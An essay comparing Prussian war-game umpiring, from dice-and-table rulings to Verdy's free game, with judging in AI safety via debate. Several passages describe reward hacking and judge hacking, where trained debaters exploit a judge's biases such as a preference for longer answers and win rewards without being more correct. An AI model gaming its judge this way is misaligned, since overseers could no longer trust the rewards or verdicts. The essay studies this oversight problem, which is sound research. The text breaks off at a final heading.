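# Rules or Judgment: What Military Umpiring Shows About Judging AI Debates

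## What umpires and debate judges decide

A war game is a simulated conflict in which players command imaginary forces and an umpire decides what happens to them. Armies have used such games to train officers and test plans since 1824, when a Prussian artillery lieutenant named von Reisswitz devised one that used dice and tables to decide the results of combat. Umpires also work in field exercises, where real soldiers fight simulated battles. Over the past two centuries, armies have repeatedly changed their minds about how strictly umpires should follow written rules and how much they should rely on their own experience.

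People who build AI systems now face a version of the same choice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge who knows less than they do and decides which of them won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and developers can train the debaters on the verdicts. AI debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes as the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly for behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. Whoever sets up a debate has to decide how much of the verdict should follow from rules written in advance, a decision armies have long experience of making.

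### The umpire's job

In the usual two-sided war game, each side knows only what real commanders in its place would know. The players decide on their moves and send them to the control group, a team of umpires under a game director. The umpires see both sets of orders and work out where the forces now stand, who has come within sight or radar range of whom, and the results of any shooting. Then they tell each side only what its own scouts and ships could have reported. The players issue new orders based on these reports, and the cycle starts again.

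In *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a textbook for students at the US Naval War College, McHugh (1966) divides an umpire's work into holding players to the rules, ruling on combat, and supplying intelligence. Even holding players to the rules can require judgment. If the rules set 16 hours for building a bridge, the umpire keeps the tanks on the near bank until that time has passed, but if they don't cover bridges, the umpire has to decide how long building one takes.

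### One torpedo, three rulings

McHugh explains the main ways of ruling through one example, in which a submarine commander manoeuvres skilfully into position and fires a torpedo at a destroyer.

Under discretionary adjudication, which the military literature calls "free", the umpire rules on their own assessment. For example, an umpire who has just watched a submarine commander make a skilful approach to a destroyer, and who may well be an old submariner, rules that the shot hit. Under rule-bound adjudication ("rigid" in the literature), the umpire looks up the shot, finds that it has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, and uses dice or a table of random numbers to determine the result. If the result is a miss, it stands however good the approach was. Semi-rigid adjudication begins the same way, but the director may change the miss to a hit, either because they think the commander earned it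 or because they think the game will be better with the destroyer sunk. Only the first reason is an opinion about what would have happened at sea.

Under the rule-bound method, dice can give two identical shots different results, but the odds are the same for an admiral's torpedo as for a lieutenant's. Some rule-bound games use averages instead of dice. In an example from *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016), a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, and scores 25 hits.

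McHugh and Turnitsa disagree about which method is slower. McHugh found discretionary umpiring quick and rule-bound umpiring tedious when done by hand. In naval games before the Second World War, three minutes of battle often took more than half an hour to work out. Turnitsa, writing fifty years later, considers discretionary rulings slow and labour-intensive. Computers probably explain much of the difference, because they sped up the arithmetic but not the umpire's deliberation. Both agree that the main weakness of discretion is that it lets in the umpire's opinions and biases. McHugh mentions conscious or unconscious prejudice in favour of one's own nation, service or branch. For Turnitsa, the main strength of discretion is that an umpire can rule on situations the rules don't cover.

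A table also relies on judgment. McHugh reports that where analysts had no test data, they asked experienced officers for educated guesses and turned the guesses into numbers. The officers made these judgments before knowing which player they would favour.

### How an AI debate works

The game that Irving and colleagues describe has few rules. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggest a very loose instruction for the judge: the winner is the one "who said the most useful true thing". In military terms, this is discretionary adjudication. At the opposite extreme, their paper also treats a game of Go as a debate about the best opening move, with the rules of Go in place of the judge.

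Because the judge knows less than the debaters, the debate has to narrow the question to one the judge can decide. The paper's example is choosing a holiday. Alice, one debater, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The dispute is now about how quickly the traveller can get a passport, and neither debater has listed everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. A debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses, because switching means admitting that the first answer was beaten.

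A mathematical example shows the narrowing more exactly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>20</sup>, which is a little over a million. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count that many primes. So Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after 20 halvings they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. Apart from that test, the judge only checks that Alice's counts for the halves add up. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob never has a false count to point to.

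Irving and colleagues state this as a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single system presents an answer for checking, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) still describe debate this way in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, as reducing a difficult question, step by step, to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

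Outside mathematics there is no halving rule, and the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it leaves as an open empirical question. The claim can fail because of the judge. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to refute it, because the judge may not accept the facts he would argue from, even though both debaters do.

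To test whether a second debater helps judges decide correctly, researchers compare debate with a protocol that has no opponent, usually consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) established consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One AI argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenters assign the answer, so the consultant defends wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use consultancy to represent ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a system's work with no opponent to object.

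### From verdict to reward

A verdict can inform whoever asked the question, and it can also help train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model solve mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeated.

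The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, not to train the debaters. The debaters therefore learned to win votes, which matches being right only as far as the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. People could not judge debates fast enough for training, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates.

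### Four questions to ask of any judge

The same questions apply to a Prussian major with a map and to a language model reading a transcript.

One question is whether different judges, or the same judge on different occasions, would give the same case the same ruling. Another is whether anything besides the merits can influence the ruling. A fluent argument might sway a judge, and in an army, the rank of the officer making the argument might too.

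Players can also game a rule, exploiting its wording or gaps to win without achieving what the rule was meant to reward. When a trained model learns to raise its score without doing the task any better, researchers call it reward hacking. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors. McHugh thought it somewhat better to show players only the rules they needed for play, since they would then be less inclined to think about how the umpires evaluate. Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts cannot hide how the judge evaluates in this way, because every reward reveals a little about what the judge accepts.

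Finally, armies and laboratories have both reformed their methods when rulings went wrong, and it matters what those reforms achieved and what new problems came with them.

### A consistent judge can be the worse one

Consistency is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how often the rulings are right. An invented example separates them.

Two judges hear the same 100 debates, and in each debate exactly one side is right. When one answer is much longer than the other, Judge A always picks the longer one. Otherwise A decides correctly. In 20 debates the much longer answer is wrong, so A makes 20 errors. If A hears the debates again, A gives the same 100 rulings. Judge B has no bias but pays poor attention, and picks the wrong side by chance one time in four, which comes to about 25 errors. On a second hearing B again makes about 25 errors, mostly in different debates.

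| Invented example, 100 debates | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before training | 20, all for the longer answer | 25, scattered |
| Rulings repeated on a second hearing | 100 | about 63 |
| Errors when a majority of three rulings decides | 20 | about 16 |
| Errors once the wrong side is much longer in 50 debates | 50 | 25 |

On an ordinary test A does better on both counts, and most people would choose it. That ranking can change if developers train debaters on the rulings, because a debater that writes much more than its opponent always wins under A. Once the wrong side does this in more than 25 debates out of 100, A is the worse judge, and at 50 it is no more accurate than a coin toss. B rules for the right side three times in four whatever the debaters do, so the reward is noisy but favours the truth. B's errors are also easier to reduce, since they are random and partly cancel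 when B judges the same debate several times, while A repeats the same errors.

A's decline is not certain. If both debaters learn to write at length, their answers will be similar in length, and A will go back to judging on the merits, with much more to read. A lot depends on whether the honest side can use the same trick or expose it.

Real judges have leanings. In 14 of 20 experimental conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), at least 70 per cent of judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers rather than rejections of right ones. Kenton and colleagues had to cap the critic's word count because their judge favoured length.

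Irving and colleagues also published a small demonstration in 2018, though they ran it for another purpose. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing six pixels for it to see. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and its errors were spread fairly randomly. Debate raised its accuracy to 88.9 per cent, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because the judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9.

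*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AISI's debate researchers, describes the general worry. Even if people are wrong about only a small share of the questions they normally meet, skilled debaters may steer every argument towards those questions. An error rate from ordinary questions, like A's 20 in 100, is therefore a poor guide to the rate after training. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the institute, makes a similar point in a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but pooling votes can make matters worse when jurors share a bias, and a jury of three A's would still favour the longer answer.

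### Where the comparison is weak

An umpire usually sees the whole map, so a naval player can hardly deceive the umpire about where the ships are. McHugh likens the control group to an "all-seeing, all-knowing" deity and recommends that umpires study both sides' plans before play. A debate judge knows less than the debaters and may depend on them for the facts.

The umpire in a war game cannot know whether a torpedo would have hit, because no torpedo existed. Records of war games can reveal inconsistent or biased rulings, but they seldom show that a ruling was wrong. Debate researchers mostly work with questions that have an answer key, so they can count a judge's errors.

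Umpires also rule mostly on moves. The submarine commander earns a hit because of where the submarine is and doesn't have to argue for it. Players do argue with umpires, and in one type of game, the matrix game, they argue for every action they take. But most of the military evidence is about judging actions, so it bears only indirectly on how well anyone judges an argument.

War games also differ from debate training in purpose. They are meant to teach officers or inform a plan, and a director may adjust a ruling to serve that aim. Most name no winner, which McHugh considers sound because a fleet that seems to have won when play stops may have no missiles left. Debate training needs a verdict every time because the reward depends on it.

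The largest difference may be scale. An officer who found a hole in the rules had only a few games in which to use it, and the umpire might notice. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on the verdicts of a fixed judge, with no opponent. Each training step used 64 answers, so a modest run of 150 to 250 steps produced between 9,600 and 16,000 graded answers. The judge accepted more and more of the answers while accuracy on fresh problems stayed flat or fell. Trained debaters will therefore probably exploit an unchanging judge more thoroughly than military experience suggests.

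## The Prussian war game of 1824: rulings by dice and tables

Georg von Reisswitz, an artillery lieutenant, developed the game of 1824 from one invented by his father, a Prussian official. The father's game, which he had given to the king in 1812, used a large board of movable terrain pieces. The son replaced the board with a printed map, wrote rules for nearly everything that could happen on it, and settled combat with dice. Karl von Müffling, chief of the Prussian general staff, recommended the game to the whole army, and each regiment received a set.

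### Two minutes at a time

The map had a scale of 1:8,000, so 12.5 centimetres represented a kilometre. Lead blocks made to the same scale stood for the troops. Each move represented two minutes, and a table set how far troops could travel in that time. Cavalry could cover 400 paces over open ground, but only 250 through light forest and 100 uphill.

Players gave written orders to the umpires, who moved the blocks. *Kriegsspiel dice* (Heinemann, 2024) describes how the umpires kept forces hidden by calling the two teams to the map in turn. Even officers on the same team could not talk to each other, so they wrote dispatches, which the umpires delivered after the time a courier would have needed. According to *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012), the game needed at least two umpires, one to move the troops and another to work out the attacks and record the losses.

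Reisswitz designed five dice, with faces cut from a printed sheet and glued onto wooden cubes. Each face carried results for several situations, so the umpire threw once and read off the figure that applied. For fire, the right figure depended on the weapon, the range and whether conditions made for good or bad effect. For close combat, the umpire chose a die according to the ratio between the two forces: die I for equal forces, II for 3 to 2, III for 2 to 1, IV for 3 to 1 and V for 4 to 1.

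### One exchange of fire

Suppose two half-battalions of line infantry, Red and Blue, are firing at each other in the open. Reisswitz valued a half-battalion of 450 men at 90 points, so each point stands for five men. The dice scores in this example are invented, but the unit values and the rules for removing units are his.

The umpire measures the range on the map. Red has a clear view, so its fire has good effect. A hedge partly blocks Blue's view, so Blue's fire has bad effect. The umpire throws die I for each side. Red's throw shows 9 points for good effect at that range, and Blue's shows 5 for bad effect. Blue therefore loses 45 men and Red loses 25. The umpire records the losses by moving each unit's pin down a printed table.

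Two minutes later the umpire throws again, and Red scores 6. Blue has now lost 15 points, or 75 men, which is a sixth of its strength. The umpire swaps Blue's block for a shorter one, which opens a gap in the line that Red can push through unless Blue has a reserve to fill it. If Blue's losses reach 45 points, the umpire takes its block off the map, because Reisswitz treated a half-battalion that had lost half its men as finished for the day's fighting.

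Each point stood for fewer men in the cavalry than in the infantry. A squadron of 90 riders was worth 60 points, so a score of 6 killed nine riders, while the same score killed 30 infantrymen. The table allowed for the riders' greater speed and looser formation.

If Red brings up more troops and charges with three times Blue's numbers, the rules call for die IV. But they also adjusted the choice of die for terrain, the type of troops and the circumstances of the attack. In one of Heinemann's examples the adjustment is three dice for the worse, which would put Red back on die I, with an even chance of winning. The throw also determines how severe the defeat is, from an orderly withdrawal to a rout, and for some time afterwards a beaten unit can neither attack nor defend itself.

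### Why Reisswitz wanted dice

Reisswitz gave two main reasons for using dice. First, fire and charges vary in their effect, because soldiers are sometimes more agitated than at other times and misjudge distances. Second, if the same attack always had the same result, players would calculate the best move and not need reserves, and the game would become an "unnatural" exercise in arithmetic.

Die I illustrates his point about reserves. An attack at even odds succeeds half the time. If the commander has kept back a second unit that can also attack at even odds when the first fails, the chance of success rises to three in four. The second unit would make no difference if such attacks always succeeded or always failed.

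So the dice were partly a defence against players who might exploit the rules, and Reisswitz included them before the army had played its first official game. The defence was incomplete, because a player who knows the odds can still plan around them, and average results are as easy to calculate as fixed ones. But with dice, the player can't be certain that a plan will work in any particular game.

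### Where the casualty figures came from

Reisswitz said that his figures for losses came from real firing trials. He had joined the Prussian artillery's testing commission in 1819 or 1820, which gave him access to about ten years of test-firing results. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, the general who had reformed the Prussian army, had published some of these results in 1813. Heinemann accepts that the figures came from Scharnhorst's tests. Wintjes, in *Kriegsspieler of the Month*, is more doubtful, because other officers soon found that some weapons in the game had very unrealistic effects. The trials may have been faulty, Reisswitz may have miscalculated, or he may have made up some of the numbers.

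McHugh, however, thinks the casualty rates rested on theory rather than experience. This may not be much of a disagreement, because he seems to mean experience of war, which he says began to supply data for the rules only after Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Tests on a firing range can show how many balls hit a target of a certain size at a certain distance, but not how well frightened men shoot while under fire. A table taken straight from the range would probably overestimate casualties.

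The casualties in the original table were in fact too high. In 1826 a group of officers including Karl von Decker began to revise it, and they tested their changes in play before publishing a supplement in 1828. The next full edition, in 1846, made infantry fire deadlier again. This may be because Prussia had begun to adopt a breech-loading rifle in 1841, or the later editors may have thought that Decker's group had reduced the casualties too much. In either case, there had been no major war since 1815 to check the figures against.

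This episode shows both a weakness and a strength of written rules. Reisswitz's table produced the same error in every regiment that used it. But because the table was printed, Decker's group could find the error and correct it for everyone at once. An umpire who privately overrates musket fire is harder to correct.

### What the umpire still decided

Vego writes that Reisswitz's method made results a matter of calculation rather than debate. This is true of the last step, but the umpire settled much of what went into the calculation. He devised the opening situation and gave each side its task. He decided which troops could see each other, how soldiers would understand an order, and what to do when the rules didn't cover a case. In the exchange between Red and Blue, he also had to decide how much the hedge mattered.

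Some of these decisions could matter more than the dice. Under the 1862 rules, as described in TooFatLardies' modern edition, *Kriegsspiel 1862*, the umpire added up each side's losses by type of troops and removed one company for every 48 points lost by infantry in close ranks. He was supposed to choose the company fairly, but removing one that holds a bridge is very different from removing one in the rear. He could also settle a long fight with a single throw if it would have little influence on the rest of the game. The players were not to argue with his decisions.

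Two umpires using the same dice and tables could therefore give the same attack different odds. A player whose attack failed could see the throw, but he couldn't easily tell how much of the failure was due to bad luck and how much to the umpire's choice of die.

### How the rulebook changed

McHugh says the same cycle has recurred many times in war gaming. Players take on larger operations and need more rules to cover what can happen, and then someone tries to reduce the number of rules and make them easier to apply. He says the game of 1824 dealt with battalions and brigades on about four square miles. In 1848, officers in Berlin played out a whole war between Prussia and Austria.

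| Year | Rules | Dice | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Reisswitz | Five special dice | |
| 1828 | Supplement by Decker and others | Seven special dice | Revised losses from fire; added odds of 5 to 1 |
| 1846 | Berlin war game society | An ordinary die, read against tables | Moved results from the dice to tables; made infantry fire deadlier |
| 1862 | Tschischwitz | An ordinary die, with one sheet of tables | Covered newer weapons; dropped some technical rules |
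| 1877 | Naumann | Special dice again, now up to a ninth | Used a standard loss and a multiplier |

Wilhelm von Tschischwitz, an infantry lieutenant, did the most to simplify the game. Heinemann considers Tschischwitz's version the most streamlined of the classic type. Tschischwitz updated it three times by 1874. Thilo von Trotha published a competing set of rules in 1870.

Some later rulebooks were shorter than earlier ones. The Berlin society's rules of 1846, *Anleitung zur Darstellung militairischer Manöver mit dem Apparat des Kriegs-Spiels*, took up 51 pages after the preface, while Trotha's *Anleitung zum Gebrauch des Kriegsspiel-Apparates zur Darstellung von Gefechtsbildern* of 1870 took up 31. Tschischwitz's rules were shorter than Reisswitz's, partly because he left out details such as the work of the engineers. But page counts probably understate what an umpire had to know. The TooFatLardies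 edition assumes that the rules Tschischwitz omitted remained in use, since officers already knew them. If so, an umpire in the 1860s had to know the new book and remember the omitted rules.

### Naumann's multiplier

A table with a separate figure for every combination of circumstances soon becomes very large. In 1877 a captain named Naumann proposed a simpler method, which took a standard loss, based on experience, and adjusted it for the circumstances with a multiplier. McHugh counts this method among the most successful attempts to make rule-bound games easier to run.

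In an example with invented numbers, the standard loss for infantry in the open, under rifle fire at a certain range, might be 10 men in two minutes. If the men are lying behind a bank, the multiplier is 0.5 and they lose 5. If they are packed into a dense column, the multiplier is 2 and they lose 20.

With three weapons, four ranges and six sets of circumstances, a full table needs a figure for each of 72 combinations. Naumann's method needs only 18 figures, made up of 12 standard losses, one for each weapon at each range, and six multipliers, one for each set of circumstances. But it assumes that each set of circumstances changes losses in the same proportion whatever the weapon. A bank that halves the losses from rifle fire may give little protection from howitzer shells, which come down from above. A full table can include that difference, but a single multiplier can't, and each exception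 added to the method makes it more like the table it replaced.

Naumann also defended dice, on grounds that Reisswitz had not stressed. Heinemann reports that Naumann thought players would see an umpire's own decisions as biased, which would harm the game and the people in it. Naumann made this argument a year after another officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed abandoning dice and tables altogether. Heinemann adds that many umpires had little or no experience of combat, so players had less reason to trust their opinions. A player who loses on a die roll has no reason to suspect the umpire of bias. That benefit depends on players believing in the procedure, and it would remain even if the tables were no more accurate than the umpire's judgment.

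### Slow games and bored umpires

The best-known critic of the old rules was Jacob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the war against France. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) sets out the complaints he published in 1873. Meckel argued that working out losses in detail slowed the game without making it much more realistic. He also argued that the rules made the umpire's work mechanical and kept him from passing on what he knew about war, so good officers found the job unattractive. Many umpires, he complained, were uninterested or incapable and made the play even more mechanical. Vego reports that this had been a problem since the early years, when directors often did not understand the game they were running. Verdy complained that the rules and tables put beginners off.

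Meckel also gave an example of a wrong result. Three Red platoons attack across an open field against two Blue platoons in a good defensive position. Red loses a third of its men on the way, which leaves the two sides equal in number, so the tables give Red a good chance of winning the final fight. Meckel thought this absurd, because real troops would have lost heart long before taking such losses. The tables treated the whole attack as one calculation and left out the effect of the losses on the men's morale.

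Other complaints had less to do with the rules. In the Twenty-Fourth Infantry Regiment, the commander stored the game away as a precious gift from the king and valued it almost as highly as the regimental flag. One game there ended in a drunken brawl, and the regiment never played again.

The tables were tedious, but officers with a war to prepare for seem to have put up with them. A bibliography of German war game publications, which Schuurman tabulates, lists none in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s. The increase began while dice and tables were still the normal method, which doesn't fit very well with Vego's claim that officers disliked war games until the 1870s because they were cumbersome. Schuurman gives the long peace and a conservative political climate as reasons for the earlier neglect, and the Berlin society reported in 1846 that the game was no longer on sale.

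### Did players game the rules?

Later writers often repeat a more serious charge, that officers learned to win by knowing the tables instead of knowing war, but there is little evidence for it from the period.

Reisswitz's remark about players calculating the best move explains why he used dice and describes a danger he hoped to avoid. Trotha came closer to describing actual play in 1870, when he wrote that the game was meant as an exercise in thinking and that players should not try to exploit the dice mathematically. Some players probably did count the odds, since people seldom warn against something nobody does. But Heinemann, who reports Trotha's remark, mentions no particular player or trick.

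When Meckel wrote that players had begun "emancipating themselves from the rules", he meant, as Schuurman explains, that they bent the rules to their liking because the rules were too inflexible. This is close to the opposite of rule gaming, which depends on someone enforcing the rule to the letter. In a passage that McHugh quotes, Meckel even doubted whether anyone in the German army played strictly by the rules. Senior officers who disliked the rules ran the games their own way.

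The charge that success depended more on knowing the rules than on knowing war may have come from an older kind of game. McHugh says this of the elaborate chess variants that German inventors produced before 1824, in which players moved the pieces themselves and had to master the rules to play. But Reisswitz's players left the tables to the umpire, and Müffling boasted that an officer who understood war could command in the game without having seen it played.

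Players also had less to gain from tricks. Reisswitz said that the player who followed his plan best had won, even if he had lost more pieces. But officers formed war game clubs that were ranked against each other, and Schuurman notes that the Magdeburg club was first in 1844. Later in the century, a bad performance could damage an officer's career. Under those conditions it would be unsurprising if some players gamed the rules, but historians rely mostly on rulebooks and reviews, which are unlikely to record it.

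Meckel's example of the three platoons suggests a different danger. A player who had studied the tables could have exploited them by charging across open fields, but Meckel was worried about honest players. He feared that a young officer would come away with "a world of illusions" about what such attacks could achieve, and discover the truth in battle. The officer would repeat the attack because it had succeeded under the tables. AI models may learn to exploit written criteria in much the same way, by repeating whatever the scoring rewards.

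## The free war game of 1876: rulings by experienced officers

To fix the fault in his three-platoon example, Meckel had the umpire judge the state of the troops at each stage of the attack before throwing the dice. Verdy had urged him to develop this version of the game. A year after it appeared, Verdy went further and left the results of combat entirely to the umpire.

### Meckel's five columns

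Meckel started from the view that war is a practical art, whereas military textbooks early in the century had treated it as a science with general principles. Schuurman reports that he wanted the umpire to be "an officer with the gift of independent action and phantasy". McHugh writes that Meckel's 1875 instructions let the director drop some of the rules, but still required him to follow the rules when assessing the effects of fire.

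Meckel's fire table, for example, listed the hits that an infantry platoon would score in two and a half minutes against each kind of target at each range. It had five columns, from "smallest effect" to "greatest effect". The umpire chose a column by considering whether the platoon had a good position, whether it had just run there, whether it was under fire itself, and how long the strain had lasted. Then he threw a die. Against cavalry 400 to 500 metres away, the lowest column ran from 5 hits on a throw of 1 to 20 hits on a 6, and the highest ran from 60 to 120.

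The choice of column could matter far more than the die. The luckiest throw in the lowest column gave only a third as many hits as the unluckiest throw in the highest, so an umpire could greatly help one side through his choice of column. But Meckel had him choose before he saw the throw, which made it a little harder to rescue a favourite. The director in McHugh's torpedo example could wait for a miss and then change it to a hit.

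In the platoon attack, the umpire would reassess the situation after each round. As Red's losses grew, he could move Red from the medium column to the small one and then to the smallest, so that the survivors who reached Blue's position would have little chance of taking it. Schuurman thinks this probably made the game more realistic, but he can't see how it made the game any faster, since the umpire now had to make several calculations instead of one. Meckel expected the army to need fewer detailed rules as more officers learned to run a game.

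### Verdy's two rooms

Verdy headed the general staff's intelligence section during the war against France and later became minister of war. His 1876 book, *Beitrag zum Kriegsspiel* ("A Contribution to the War Game"), was meant to teach new umpires through a worked example rather than a set of rules. It followed one invented game set near Leipzig from start to finish, gave every decision the umpire made, and commented on what the commanders should have done instead.

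The game needed two rooms, one with a general map for the umpire and an assistant, and one with a larger-scale map. While Red explained its plans to the umpire, Blue studied the larger-scale map and made its own. Then the sides changed places. As in Reisswitz's game, the umpire worked out the movements and showed each side only the enemy troops it could have seen, but he decided the result of any fighting himself. The assistant kept a record for the discussion afterwards.

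McHugh says the players explained their intentions to the umpire, while Schuurman says they submitted written orders once the two forces were in sight of each other. Both probably happened, since *Kriegsspiel*, the Spectator's December 1884 review of the English translation, describes commanders who gave their orders "verbally and in writing".

The umpire had almost no fixed data. Verdy supplied the space each formation took up, such as 200 yards for a battalion, and the speed of fresh troops on good roads. Infantry marched at 80 yards a minute and cavalry trotted at 235 yards a minute. The umpire could reduce these speeds for tired men, bad roads or difficult ground.

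Suppose a Red battalion is 2,400 yards from a bridge and a Blue squadron is 4,700 yards from it on the other side. Both set off at six o'clock. The infantry need 30 minutes and the cavalry 20, so Blue arrives first and has ten minutes to prepare. If the umpire decides that rain has softened Blue's road and cuts the cavalry's speed to 150 yards a minute, Blue needs just over 31 minutes and Red gets there first. The book has no rule for the size of that cut. If the two forces then fight for the bridge, the umpire decides who wins, what losses each side takes and how long the fight lasts, with no table to consult.

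Sources disagree about whether the umpire could also throw a die. According to the International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules*, a guide by present-day players, Verdy let the umpire set odds and throw an ordinary die, or use no die at all. McHugh and Schuurman both write that Verdy did away with dice. Schuurman worked from the German text and is the better authority on what Verdy proposed, but the modern players may be right about what some umpires did. In the Spectator's general account of the game in 1884, a die still decides fights between forces of about equal strength.

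### The argument from staff rides

Verdy defended his method by comparing it to the staff ride, an exercise the army already trusted. On a staff ride, officers travelled over real country and commanded imaginary troops, giving written orders to an umpire. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, led one every year from 1858 to 1881. Vego writes that Moltke decided the outcomes from his own expertise and experience, without dice. Verdy argued that if this method was good enough for the men who planned Prussia's wars, officers could use it indoors with a map.

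The premise seems to be true, since both Vego and Schuurman accept that the rides ran on judgment. The inference from the rides to the war game is weaker. On the rides, Moltke was the most senior officer present and had planned real campaigns, and his players were mostly trained staff officers. Verdy wrote his book for a group about as large as a detached battalion could assemble, where the best available umpire might be a major. The rides also simulated the movements of whole army corps, and a director could teach a good deal about those without getting the result of each firefight right.

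Better support came from war games themselves. Verdy wrote that his own war game club had made similar changes nearly twenty years earlier. Trotha, who had published a set of rules with dice, reviewed Verdy's book and remarked that it essentially described what players of the older game already did. McHugh calls Verdy's game the first example of discretionary umpiring, but Schuurman found an anonymous book, published in Zurich in 1840, that contains a free war game for militia officers. By 1876 officers had shown that a game could run without tables, but nobody had given two umpires the same situation to see whether they would rule alike.

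### What the umpires' judgment rested on

German officers in 1876 had fought three wars in the previous twelve years, and many umpires had seen modern rifles used against men. This gave them an advantage over Reisswitz's generation, who had relied on test firings and memories of muskets. But veterans of the same war could draw different lessons from it. Some German officers concluded from the campaign of 1870 that junior commanders should have more freedom. Alfred von Schlieffen, who later became chief of the general staff, was shocked by how those commanders had used the freedom they already had. Two veterans serving as umpires could easily have ruled differently on a captain who attacked without orders.

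Shared training probably did more to make the umpires agree. The army was adopting what it later called mission tactics, under which a commander says what he wants done and leaves his subordinate to decide how. This works only if officers think similarly, and Moltke's staff taught them to do so through staff rides, war games and lectures. Staff officers then spent time with the regiments and passed the approach on. Umpires with this background would tend to find the same plans sensible, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes, which their agreement would hide.

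Later games show signs of both effects. Before 1914 the German and Russian general staffs each used free war games to test a campaign much like the one they would fight in East Prussia, and Schuurman reports that they drew similar conclusions. This is about as close as the history comes to a check by a second umpire. German games during the First World War also showed that the offensive planned for spring 1918 was very unlikely to be decisive, and it wasn't. But Vego notes that when Schlieffen rehearsed his invasion of France through Belgium, the games routinely ended with the French army surrounded. The invasion of 1914 did not surround it. His successor had changed the plan by then, so the comparison isn't exact, but Schlieffen was directing games about his own idea. All three cases concern the movements of armies, so they provide little evidence about rulings on single fights.

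The last safeguard was discussion. On a staff ride the umpire could decide as he saw fit, but the army expected him to give his reasons at the review afterwards. An umpire who knows he will have to explain a ruling to a room of officers has reason to think it through first, and the players learn something they couldn't learn from a die roll. The safeguard is modest, because by then the ruling has already shaped the rest of the game, and a confident officer can find reasons for almost any decision. It was also easy to lose. In The Spectator's 1884 description of the closing discussion, the umpires criticised the players' operations, but the reviewer did not mention anyone asking the umpires to explain their own rulings.

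### More games, then fewer veterans

Verdy's method spread quickly. A French translation, *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre*, came out in 1877, and most later German war games followed his approach. Vego writes that play became more popular and frequent with the free game, and that by the 1880s regiments were holding a game once a month through the winter.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Verdy. Prussia's victories had made the war game fashionable, an imperial decree encouraged it, and Moltke had supported it for decades. Publications about war games fell from 31 in the 1870s to 7 in the 1880s. This doesn't necessarily mean that officers played less, since a game without tables doesn't need a new rulebook every few years. The simpler method probably helped, because it removed the part of the game that officers complained about most.

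Later accounts add that the free game then ran into trouble. The clearest, OpAnalytics' *Background and History of War Games* (course notes prepared for the Australian Defence Force in 2020), gives two reasons. The veterans of the 1860s and 1870s gradually retired, and players gave less weight to their successors' rulings. Umpires might also feel obliged to give way to players who outranked them.

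The first reason fits the dates. An officer who was 25 in 1870 was 55 in 1900, and Germany fought no major European war in between. But the notes cite no evidence, and German writers of the time described the problem differently. Meckel and Naumann warned in the 1870s, when veterans were still plentiful, that a free game needed very good umpires, and thought that regiments might do better with written rules. Verdy himself mentioned groups that soon gave up the game, explaining, "We have no one here who knows how to conduct the game properly". In 1905 Karl Litzmann, who had directed the German war college, blamed dissatisfaction with war games mainly on people who had not mastered the technique, and advised directors not to credit themselves with skill they didn't have. So good umpires were already scarce before the veterans retired, and the retirements probably made the shortage worse.

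Good umpires were scarce in England too. The Spectator's reviewer thought that "a good umpire is probably as rare as a good commander", and that this scarcity was a large part of what held the game back there.

The German evidence for the second reason is even thinner. Neither Schuurman nor Vego describes a German umpire of this period giving way to a senior player, and on the rides that Moltke and Schlieffen led, the director outranked everyone. The documented cases of senior officers setting rulings aside come from later wars and other countries. The danger is still plausible, because a colonel can more easily pressure a captain who rules by his own judgment than one who reads the result from a table. But in the German games, the more likely risk was that the director was so senior that nobody would tell him he was wrong.

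### The American case for tables

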